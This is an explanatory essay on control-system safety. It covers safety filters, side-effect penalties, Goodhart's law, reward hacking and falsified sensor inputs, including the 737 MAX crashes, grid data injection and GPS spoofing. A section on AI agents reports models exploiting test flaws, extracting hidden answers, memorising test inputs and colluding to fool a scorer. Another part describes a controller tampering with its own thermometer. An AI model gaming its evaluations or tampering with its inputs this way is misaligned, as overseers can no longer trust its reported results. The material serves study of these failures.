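Such sets are hard to construct for complicated machines. According to *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (Freire and Nicotra, 2025), engineers often settle for "candidate" barrier functions, which are easier to design and perform well after tuning but lack the guarantee. The paper's method starts from a backup policy that can bring the system to rest at a safe point. The function h is then the smallest margin the system would have at any future time if the backup policy took over now.

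The equipment must also be strong enough. If a worn cooling unit can deliver only 0.4 °C of cooling a minute, the filter has no allowed action above 31 °C. In fact, no starting temperature is safe with that unit, because the hall warms by 0.1 °C a minute even at full cooling. The designer can discover this beforehand only by including the unit's real capacity in the analysis.

### When the limit holds and the rest goes wrong

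Even with an accurate model, a valid safe set and enough power, the filter guarantees only that h stays at or above zero. Several results from 2025 show how badly the rest of the system can behave while that guarantee holds.

One problem is that a safety filter can leave a system stuck short of its target. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when an engineer adds a filter to a controller that reliably brings a system to its target. If a robot's target lies directly behind an obstacle, the controller may push the robot straight ahead while the filter cancels the push, so the robot stays at the edge of the safe set indefinitely without breaching any limit.

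Mestres and colleagues show that when a system moves in two dimensions and has a bounded unsafe region, such as a single obstacle, at least one such sticking point exists. Some of these points matter little because only a few exact starting positions lead to them, but others attract every path that comes near. In one example, an attracting point exists no matter which target-reaching controller the designer chooses. They also found that a filtered system can move away without bound, and that it can circle forever unless the designer chooses the filter's settings carefully.

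The drift can be harder to notice, because the filter may not track the quantity that drifts. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) simulated a pole balanced on a cart, with a limit of 60° on the pole's tilt. The controller applied a torque between pole and cart to bring the pole to 55°, but without the filter it overshot 60° on the way. The filter prevented the overshoot by pushing the cart sideways. The cart had no drag, so it kept the momentum from these pushes and drifted away while the pole stayed within its limit.

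Choi and colleagues stopped the drift by adding a second condition to the filter, which limited the cart's motion. In another example, with only one control input, they showed that a third variable would grow without bound under every action the filter allowed, so they concluded that a designer must not use the filter there. Their analysis assumes that actions can be as strong as necessary, and they note that real limits can make the system harder to stabilise.

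Designers can test for some of these problems in advance. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives conditions for when a filter will create unwanted resting points or let the system run away. The conditions cover linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, with a single limit of similarly simple form. If the system has only one control input, the test results don't depend on the filter or controller settings, so retuning cannot remove the fault. There is not yet a full account for other systems.

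### Limits that conflict

A controller that protects several quantities may be able to keep each limit separately but not all of them together. Suppose the hall uses outside air for cooling, and a nearby fire fills that air with smoke. A limit on dust now restricts the air intake, so the hall can cool by at most 0.4 °C a minute. Above 31 °C, the temperature condition requires faster cooling than that, so no action satisfies both conditions.

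Freire and Nicotra's definition of a barrier function requires that every safe state have a single action that meets all the conditions at once. If the designer hasn't checked that such an action always exists, the filter's minimisation problem may have no solution. The software then returns an error, and the equipment does whatever it does by default.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking beforehand, for linear systems, whether a solution exists throughout a region of states. The method also identifies conflicts that no filter setting can remove. If there is one, the designer has to keep the system out of that region or change the limits or the equipment.

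A common remedy is a slack variable, which lets the filter breach a constraint by some amount and adds a penalty for the breach to the quantity the filter minimises. The filter can then always find a solution, but the constraint has become a penalty again. If both limits have slack variables, which one the filter breaches depends on the two penalties.

Designers can instead rank the limits. The filter first finds the actions that satisfy the most important limit, then picks one of these that breaches the next limit least. In the smoky hall, heat can ruin the servers within minutes, while dust might take months to harm them, so temperature should rank first. The controller might also avoid the choice by suspending some computing jobs to slow the warming, but only if the company has given it that option. The ranking is a judgement about what matters more, so people need to make it before the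 conflict arises.

### Quantities nobody thought to name

Ranking doesn't protect a quantity that isn't on the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that leaves every unnamed attribute unchanged. Suppose three goods start at 0.5, 1.5 and 1, with a true utility of −0.29. If the third, unnamed good has to stay at 1, the robot can only move resources between the first two, and it ends with one unit of each and a true utility of 0. In general, if the unnamed attributes stay fixed and the objective matches the person's preferences over the named ones, every gain in the robot's score is also a gain for the person.

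A robot cannot easily hold something constant if nobody has specified it, so researchers have tried to penalise side effects in general. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a large penalty on the difference between the actual world and the world as it would be if the AI system had never existed. Later proposals measure what the controller makes possible or impossible.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises the loss of options. It compares the current state with a baseline, usually the state the world would be in if the controller had done nothing:

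penalty = average over all states s of max(0, reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s))

Here reach(x, s) measures how easily the controller can get from x to s, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediate. In the simplest version, it is 1 for every state the controller can eventually reach. If the baseline leaves all ten states reachable and the controller's actions make three of them unreachable, the penalty is 0.3. Breaking a server beyond repair carries a penalty, even though the designer never mentioned servers, because the controller can no longer reach the states in which the server works.

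Attainable utility preservation, proposed by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli in 2019, uses a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, let Qᵢ(a) be the score the controller could achieve on that goal after taking action a:

penalty = average over goals i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(wait)|

Suppose the controller could score 10 on one auxiliary goal and 8 on another after waiting, but 4 and 9 after taking some action. The differences are 6 and 1, so the penalty, their average, is 3.5. Penalizing gains as well as losses discourages the controller from acquiring abilities its task doesn't require, but it can also discourage useful improvements, such as repairing a second cooling unit.

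Both methods depend heavily on how the designer defines doing nothing. In the server hall, a controller that does nothing leaves the cooling off, and the servers overheat. Letting them overheat therefore has no side effects when measured against that baseline. The designer could use "keep the current settings" as the baseline instead, but then she needs to know that those settings are safe. The starting state is a poor baseline too, because the controller would have a reason to undo changes that other people make.

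These penalties also don't remove the need to decide which effects matter. Relative reachability can penalize a loss only if the controller's description of the world includes it, so if the description omits noise outside the building, there is no penalty for disturbing the neighbours. Treating all states equally also gives the loss of a trivial option as much weight as the loss of an important one. The penalties also miss fully reversible harms, such as noise that stops each morning and leaves every option open.

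Each penalty also needs a weight against the main objective, so a large enough gain in that objective can outweigh it. If the weight is too high, the controller does nothing useful. A constraint that caps the penalty would stop gains from outweighing it, but the designer would still have to decide how much side effect to allow without knowing what the effects will be. Researchers first tested both methods in small grid worlds, where a computer can list every state, which is impossible in a real building. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expected that limiting a machine's impact would remain hard to implement robustly.

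## Proxy metrics and what happens when they are optimised

People often cannot measure the thing they want to protect. The company with the server hall wants its servers to last, but it cannot observe wear inside a running server. Instead, it uses the temperature of the air around the servers as a proxy metric for wear.

A proxy metric stands in for something people value, and improving the metric helps them as long as the two are correlated. Optimisation tends to weaken that correlation. This differs from leaving a quantity out of the objective entirely, where nothing in the objective preserves the quantity and the controller may drive it to its minimum.

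### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this effect, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure occurs because a high score partly reflects luck. Suppose the company tries 1,000 controller settings for an hour each, all of which keep the air at or below 27 °C, and picks the one that appears to save the most electricity. That setting probably had a light computing load or cool weather during its hour, so it will save less later.

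An *extremal* failure occurs when optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the metric no longer tracks the value. When all the cooling units run about equally, the average of the hall's temperature sensors is a good guide to the temperature of the hottest servers. A controller that minimises the cost of holding the average at 27 °C may switch off the units in one corner and overcool the rest of the hall, so that the corner reaches 35 °C while the average stays at 27 °C.

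In the *causal* case, acting on the metric doesn't improve the value because something else caused the link between them. Suppose the hall's records show few overheating alarms on days when the fans ran slowly, and a light computing load caused both. A controller rewarded for slow fans will slow them on busy days too, and the hall will overheat. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained on a learned measure of quality may produce longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant also include direct manipulation of the metric in this category, as when a teacher changes students' grades or a controller alters its own sensor.

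In *adversarial* cases, someone with other goals exploits the metric. If the company pays a contractor for each cooling fault it repairs, the contractor profits from letting small faults develop. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding the snakes.

### How much of a high score is error

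The regressional case has a simple formula. Let V be the true value of an option, measured from the average option, and E an independent error. The metric is:

M = V + E

If V and E both follow the normal distribution and E averages zero, the expected value given a score of m is:

m × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

Here var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the value's share of the total variance in the scores. If the value and the error have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so on average half of any high score is error.

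Suppose the true savings of the company's settings and the errors in the hourly trials both have a standard deviation of 4 kWh. A setting that scores 10 kWh above average should then save about 5 kWh more than average in the long run, or half its score. If each trial lasts four hours and the errors in different hours are independent, the error variance falls from 16 to 4, and the fraction of the score that should last rises from 1/2 to 16/20. A score of 8 kWh above average in a four-hour trial therefore predicts a saving of 6.4 kWh above average, which is better than the 5 kWh predicted by a score of 10 in a one-hour trial.

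*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this mechanism as seemingly the easiest to overcome, because anyone who knows the variances can make this correction. The correction makes the company's expectations realistic, but it cannot recover the savings lost by picking an option that scored well partly by luck. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that every inexact metric has this problem. In this model, though, a higher score always means a higher expected value, so relying on the metric leads to disappointment but not harm.

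### Errors with heavy tails

That result depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare. Suppose instead that in one trial out of 1,000, a fault in the electricity meter adds 40 kWh to the apparent saving. The table gives the expected true saving, in kWh, of a setting picked at random from those above a given score:

| Score | Normal error only | With the meter fault |
|---|---|---|
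| at least 10 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| at least 20 | 10.7 | 1.8 |
| at least 30 | 15.5 | 0.2 |

The meter fault hardly matters at moderate scores. But nearly every setting with a very high score got it because its meter failed, and such settings are on average no better than any others.

A fault of one fixed size is a crude version of a heavy-tailed error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when someone accepts only options that score above a threshold and keeps raising it. It proves that if the error is independent of the value, heavy-tailed, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, the expected value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options, because a very high score almost always comes from one huge error.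 If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and the value has no upper bound, the expected value instead grows without limit.

Whether a metric's error is independent of the true value matters as much as how heavy the error's tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the metric measures very good and very bad options exactly but has normally distributed errors for ordinary ones. The errors average zero at every level of value, yet nearly all the highest scores belong to ordinary options with large errors, so selecting for extreme scores again achieves nothing.

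In these cases, the extra optimisation is useless but harmless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, over-optimising the metric makes things worse. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal.

### Proxies that are always safe to improve

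Ideally, a higher score on the proxy would never mean a worse result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this a definition. Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and P(π) its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

P(π) < P(π′) and J(π) > J(π′)

If there is no such pair, it is unhackable. Ties are acceptable, so the proxy may ignore a difference but must never reverse one.

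In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot has to choose a fixed set of rooms. If the robot may also choose at random, this proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, on nine days out of ten, earns an average of 0.9 points a day under both the proxy and the owner's scoring. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's scoring, so the proxy ranks it lower even though it is worth more to the owner.

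Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. If the controller can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The argument is easiest for controllers that can make one random choice at the start and stick to it:

1. If the proxy is unhackable, some policy is best on both measures and some policy is worst on both.
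2. Randomising between these two, in different proportions, produces every level of reward in between.
3. Any other policy therefore equals one such mixture on true reward and one on proxy reward.
4. If these two mixtures differ, one halfway between them beats the policy on one measure and loses to it on the other, so the proxy is hackable.
5. In an unhackable proxy they must therefore be the same mixture for every policy, which means that both measures give the same ranking.

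Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help. But if the controller must choose from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists as long as at least two of them behave differently. A company that restricts its controller to twenty tested programs could have such a proxy, but it would need to know a good deal about the programs' true ranking to find it.

This definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the controller would never find either one, so hackable proxies often cause no trouble. They cite an experiment in which another team built flawed proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which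 starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. For the company, the reference policy is the settings it already has.

### When maximising a proxy does harm

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks when a proxy has this effect. He considers proxies that track only some features of what people value. The theorem about omitted quantities shows only that the untracked features end at their minimum, which may be tolerable, so he adds one of two conditions:

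- *Minimal Balance*: in every best feasible state, at least one untracked feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot produce the best result.
- *Actual Balance*: at the start, some untracked feature is above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

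He finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. A university department that maximises its number of publications may gain at first by accepting slightly less significant papers. But if significance falls to its minimum, no number of papers makes up for the loss.

In his main example, the true utility is happiness (x) plus beauty (y), and the proxy is happiness alone. Neither x nor y can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. If both start at 3, the true utility is 6. Maximising happiness raises it to about 4.25 but reduces beauty to zero, so the true utility falls by about 1.75.

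If both start at 2, however, maximising the proxy is slightly better than doing nothing. Neth makes no assumption about the path, but suppose the optimiser uses up spare resources first:

| Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first step improves the proxy at no cost to beauty. After that, ever smaller gains in happiness use up all the beauty.

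The first step also illustrates the main argument for using proxies. Early in optimisation there are often improvements that sacrifice little else, and stopping there captures most of the benefit. A proxy can also take much less effort to find than the true utility. The best possible utility in this example is about 6.64, which is 2.4 more than maximising the proxy achieves, so finding and maximising the true utility is worthwhile only if doing so uses up less than 2.4 in utility. Neth accepts that proxies can help in the short run, and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care.

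It is hard to know when to stop optimising a proxy. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate this turning point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. Moderately optimising a decent proxy is therefore usually a good bet if people also check the results in some other way. If the controller keeps optimising and people see only the metric, Neth's conditions are the better guide.

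### Limiting the optimisation

The simplest limit is to stop when things get worse. Neth suggests optimising a proxy until the true value starts to fall, then looking for a better proxy. People then need to know only whether the true value is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, because harm may be delayed or have some other cause. In the server hall, wear might take a year to show up as failures, and by then the company may also have bought different servers.

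*Quantilising*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, means choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction of ordinary options instead of taking the best-scoring one. Ordinary options are those that some trusted process would produce, such as settings an experienced engineer might pick. The idea, as *Embedded Agency* explains, is that typical options stay within the range where the metric works, while extreme optimisation leaves it.

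If the controller picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of ordinary settings, no setting becomes more than ten times as likely as before. If one ordinary setting in 1,000 would ruin the servers, the chance of ruin is therefore at most one in 100, however inaccurate the metric is for such settings. A controller that always picks the highest-scoring setting has no such bound.

The price is a lower gain when the metric is good. With the company's 1,000 settings, the expected true savings are roughly:

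| Method | Normal error only | With the meter fault |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 9.2 kWh | 3.9 kWh |
| Random pick from the top tenth | 5.0 kWh | 4.9 kWh |

The company gives up almost half of the possible saving to guard against a fault that may not exist. Quantilising also relies on the trusted process, since a bad setting that engineers often pick can become up to ten times more common, and the risks add up over many decisions.

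*Regularising* penalises the controller for moving away from known behaviour. Developers of language models commonly do this when they train a model on a reward learned from human judgements. If π₀ is the original policy, training aims to:

maximise (average reward of π) − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as π favours actions that π₀ would rarely take. The designer picks β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its old behaviour.

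Kwa and colleagues prove that a penalty on KL divergence from the original policy works well if the error in the reward is light-tailed and independent of the value. If the original policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty. Suppose one answer in a million mistakenly receives a reward of a million. A model that gives such an answer once in 1,000 times increases its average reward by about 1,000 with a KL divergence of only about 0.006, although its other 999 answers are no better than before.

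Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, mostly on random or machine-generated text, and found that the rewards looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high rewards, but what they found was too improbable, and its reward too modest, to exploit easily. This is reassuring about those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of all possible text. The results do not explain why earlier experiments found that training too hard on a learned reward reduces true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors in those learned rewards were not independent of quality.

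Even when the reward is accurate, a strong penalty limits improvement along with error. Capping the reward is another way to remove heavy tails. But for a program that trades shares, a capped reward would no longer reflect the size of very large gains or losses, which may be the ones that matter most.

### AI agents and their tests

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described adversarial failures as unlikely to appear in its results, because its models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. AI agents now manipulate proxies often enough to interfere with measurements of their capabilities.

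METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. On some tasks the model exploited flaws in the test environment or used forbidden methods, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

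| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it notes that the wording of instructions can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also took part in an investigation of a July hacking incident. According to the summary in Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents had worked together for days to trick their scorer into accepting cheats.

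Controlled studies give a better idea of how common this is. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on three kinds of prediction task with a shortcut hidden in the data. In one task, records from the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could score well by looking up a device's past results instead of learning the general pattern. The lookup was useless on a hidden test with new devices.

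AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading, because the model recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. The rate was only 16.3% in the third task, which had no pattern to find.

In half the runs, the instructions asked for a high score without mentioning validity, so an agent that took the shortcut arguably did what it was told. But a rule against such shortcuts reduced the average hacking rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that change came from GPT-5.4, and the rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro rose. For six of the seven agents, another AI judge found signs that the agent was aware of the problem, such as naming the shortcut, in at least 88% of the hacking runs it examined. More precise instructions may therefore not fix the behaviour. The tasks were artificial,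 though, and several of these models already have successors.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used larger programming jobs, from a small data parser to an entire operating system. Agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together as the specification required. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had only memorised the test inputs. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More attempts did not reliably close the gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap entirely.

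Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent that honestly tries to build a database but gets the interactions between features wrong would also produce a gap. In both cases, however, the metric overstates the program's quality to a supervisor who sees only the visible tests.

Other researchers try to separate cheating from incompetence. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the specification, so no correct solution can pass and any pass is a hack. This measure still has errors, and the researchers had to discard 120 of 696 altered tasks in one part of the benchmark because the test files were broken. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared several ways of detecting cheating on programming problems. An AI judge worked very well in clear cases, and hidden tests added little. They also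 observed explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

A second measurement that the controller cannot read or influence is still useful, because it can show that the first has stopped tracking what people want. In the server hall, technicians could open a few servers every three months and look for damage. The company would have to use these inspections sparingly when choosing settings. If it tried hundreds of settings and kept the one with the best inspection results, the inspections would become another target, and that setting's result would again be partly luck.

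## Wrong and falsified sensor inputs

A controller regulates the sensor's reading, not the actual air temperature, so even a good metric is useless if its value is false. Every sensor makes small random errors, which designers allow for with a margin. A large, lasting error is worse because the controller then drives the hall toward the wrong temperature.

Let T be the true temperature and r the target, and suppose the thermometer reads b degrees too low:

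reading = T − b

A controller that accumulates past error, as the PID design does, adjusts the cooling until the reading equals the target. At that point T − b = r, so:

T = r + b

If the target is 27 °C and the thermometer reads 6 °C too low, the controller holds the air at 33 °C, which is above the limit.

Tighter control doesn't help. Suppose a simpler controller cools the hall by k × (reading − r) degrees a minute. The temperature settles where this cooling balances the hall's warming of 0.5 °C a minute, so k × (T − b − r) = 0.5, which gives:

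T = r + b + 0.5/k

The air settles at 35 °C with k = 0.25, at 33.5 °C with k = 1, and at 33.05 °C with k = 10. A stronger controller brings the air closer to 33 °C but never brings it down to 27 °C.

Meanwhile, the supervisor's screen shows a steady 27 °C or slightly more. A safety filter that uses the same thermometer would let the true temperature rise to 38 °C. The first visible effect of the fault is an energy saving, as electricity use falls from 100 to 76 kWh an hour. To discover the fault, someone needs information that doesn't come from that thermometer.

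A false reading can come from a fault, an attacker or the controller's own actions. These sources need different remedies, even though the false reading affects the controller's calculations in the same way.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If the angle is too large, the wings stall and lose lift. The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose. Boeing gave it a program called MCAS, which lowered the nose when the angle became too large in manual flight with the flaps up. It did so by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail. MCAS used only one of the two sensors on each flight, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigators.

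On 28 October 2018, engineers replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21° too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. On the next flight, MCAS activated 12 times before the crew stopped it by cutting power to the stabilizer's motor. They landed safely, but their written report left out the stabilizer problem. The following morning, the aircraft took off as Flight 610 with the same sensor and crashed into the sea, killing everyone on board.

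On both flights, MCAS kept acting for the same reason:

1. The left sensor's reading was above the threshold, so the software treated the aircraft as close to a stall.
2. MCAS moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5° to push the nose down.
3. The pilots countered with switches on their control wheels, which also reset MCAS.
4. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS acted again.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would fully reverse each stabilizer movement MCAS made. When they reversed only part of a movement, the rest accumulated, and two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the nose-down limit. Pulling back on the control column normally stops the stabilizer from pushing the nose down, but Boeing had designed this function not to work while MCAS was active.

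The right sensor read about 21° lower, but MCAS never compared the two. Boeing had intended a cockpit message to appear whenever the sensors differed by at least 10° for 10 seconds. By mistake, the display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Lion Air had not, so neither the pilots nor the mechanics saw the message.

Boeing used a single sensor because it rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which allows a failure probability of one in 100,000. The next category, "hazardous", requires less than one in 10 million. KNKT roughly estimated one sensor failure per million flight hours, so a single sensor met the first standard but not the second. The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. KNKT lists nine contributing factors, including missed calibration checks,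 incomplete maintenance records and the crew's difficulty managing many alerts at once.

On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed and killed all 157 people on board. Its left sensor reached 74.5° while the right one showed 15.3° (Flight Safety Foundation, 2019). The Ethiopian investigators found that the most probable cause was repeated MCAS commands triggered by the false reading (finding reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives). Other investigators disputed parts of their report. The US NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. France's BEA (2023) agreed about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance. MCAS responded the same way to a calibration error and a broken vane because it received only the sensor's reading.

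The redesigned MCAS software compares both sensors. If they differ by at least 5.5° for a specified time (Aviation Today, 2020), the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight, according to a document from the US Senate Commerce Committee. This is acceptable only because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. A controller whose task must continue would have to work out which sensor was right.

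### False readings that fit the model

Comparing sensors exposes a single faulty sensor because its reading disagrees with the rest, but an attacker who can alter several readings can make them agree.

Power-grid operators use a more general version of this comparison. Their software takes many measurements, z, and calculates the grid's state, x, using a model of how the two are related. In the simplest, linear version:

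z = H × x + measurement error

The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the measurements, z. It then calculates the residual, z − H × x̂, where H is a table of numbers that describes the grid. The residual is the part of the measurements that the estimate doesn't explain. If it is larger than a set threshold, the software looks for bad data, as *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (2016) describes.

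In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that this check has a blind spot. Suppose the falsified measurements differ from the real ones by H × c, where c is any change in the state. They then look exactly like measurements from a grid whose state is x + c. The estimate shifts by c, and the residual stays the same, as *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) also explains:

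(z + H × c) − H × (x̂ + c) = z − H × x̂

Suppose one thermometer in the server hall measures the air before it reaches the servers and another measures it afterwards. According to the model, the servers warm the air by 10 °C, and the true temperatures are 33 °C and 43 °C. If only the first thermometer reads 6 °C too low, the readings are 27 °C and 43 °C, and the gap of 16 °C raises an alarm. If both read 6 °C too low, the readings are 27 °C and 37 °C. The gap of 10 °C matches the model, so the check raises no alarm.

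Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, found that the weakness does not depend on detailed knowledge of the system, although the linear argument seems to require an attacker who knows H. They studied the more realistic equations of alternating-current grids, where the check can fail whenever the false measurements form a combination that the grid's physics allows. They conclude that grids also need other kinds of defence.

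If an attacker cannot alter a particular measurement, the corresponding entry of H × c must be zero, which restricts the possible changes c. If the protected measurements are enough to determine the state by themselves, c must be 0. In the two-thermometer example, securing either thermometer would be enough to ensure this, provided that the model is right.

### Satellite navigation

Aircraft calculate their position and the time from satellite signals such as GPS. Jamming drowns out these signals, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with false ones, so the receiver may calculate a wrong position that looks normal. Pilots can notice a missing position more easily than a wrong one.

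Wrong and falsified sensor inputs are both now common. Telangana Today (2026) reports an estimate by the airline association IATA that GPS was lost 59 times per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022. That rate can miss spoofing that gives the receiver a false position without a loss of signal. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to an Aviation Week article summarised in the RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The RNT Foundation piece also quotes a belief that actual cases are 50 times more frequent than reported ones. RTÉ cites industry data showing more than 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents in 2024. Because these totals differ so much, the upward trend is better established than the number of incidents.

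Interference with satellite navigation extends well beyond war zones. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) lists affected airspace around Iceland, Brazil and India. In July 2026, EASA revised its safety bulletin again and warned that incidents were becoming more severe and more sophisticated.

EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will continue for the foreseeable future. One concern is that many aircraft functions use the same satellite signal, so a false position can affect navigation, the position data that air traffic controllers see, and the system that warns pilots of nearby terrain. In the short term, the plan relies mainly on procedures and on ground-based radio beacons as a backup. Later measures include better antennas, navigation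 that combines several kinds of sensor, and receivers that reliably recover after leaving an affected area.

### Cold air on the thermometer

A controller can also falsify its own readings. Suppose the cooling controller can aim the air vents, and the company has told it to minimise electricity use while keeping the reading at or below 27 °C. If a small stream of cold air aimed at the thermometer lowers the reading by 6 °C, the controller can leave the hall at 33 °C and save nearly 24 kWh an hour.

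Software that learns by trial and error can falsify a thermometer reading without any information about what a thermometer is. It may try a vent position that lowers the reading, record an acceptable reading and a lower electricity bill, and use that position again. The reading is now T − b(u), where T is the true temperature and the error b depends on the controller's action u. An ordinary fault doesn't tend to favour the objective, but here a larger error allows a larger saving, so better optimisation makes the reading less accurate. A technician who tests the thermometer with the vents in their usual position will not detect the error.

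Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs. A learning system that rewrites the code that calculates its reward is tampering with the function. The cold air is an example of input tampering. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also lists influencing the people whose judgements train a learned reward as a form of tampering.

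Everitt and colleagues analyse these cases with cause-and-effect diagrams. In the server hall, one arrow runs from the vents to the reading and another from the reading to the reward, so the controller can increase its reward by changing the reading. The proposed solutions remove one of these causal links. For example, a designer could score each plan by the air temperature it would produce, as predicted from earlier observations, instead of by the reading. Cooling only the thermometer would then not raise the score. Everitt and colleagues find that their design principles, used together, can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering.

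This requires a model that distinguishes the air temperature from the thermometer reading. A model trained only to predict the reading would predict a cool hall when the vent points at the thermometer. A simpler option is that the company could put the thermometer out of reach of the vents, or have people check the hall with another thermometer that is not connected to the controller.

### How many sensors are enough

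If several sensors measure the same thing, the controller can use the median, which is the middle reading when they are in order. With 2s + 1 sensors, the median is reliable even if any s of them are false:

1. The median and the s readings below it make s + 1 readings. At most s are false, so at least one is correct.
2. The same is true of the median and the s readings above it.
3. So the median always lies between two correct readings, or equals one.

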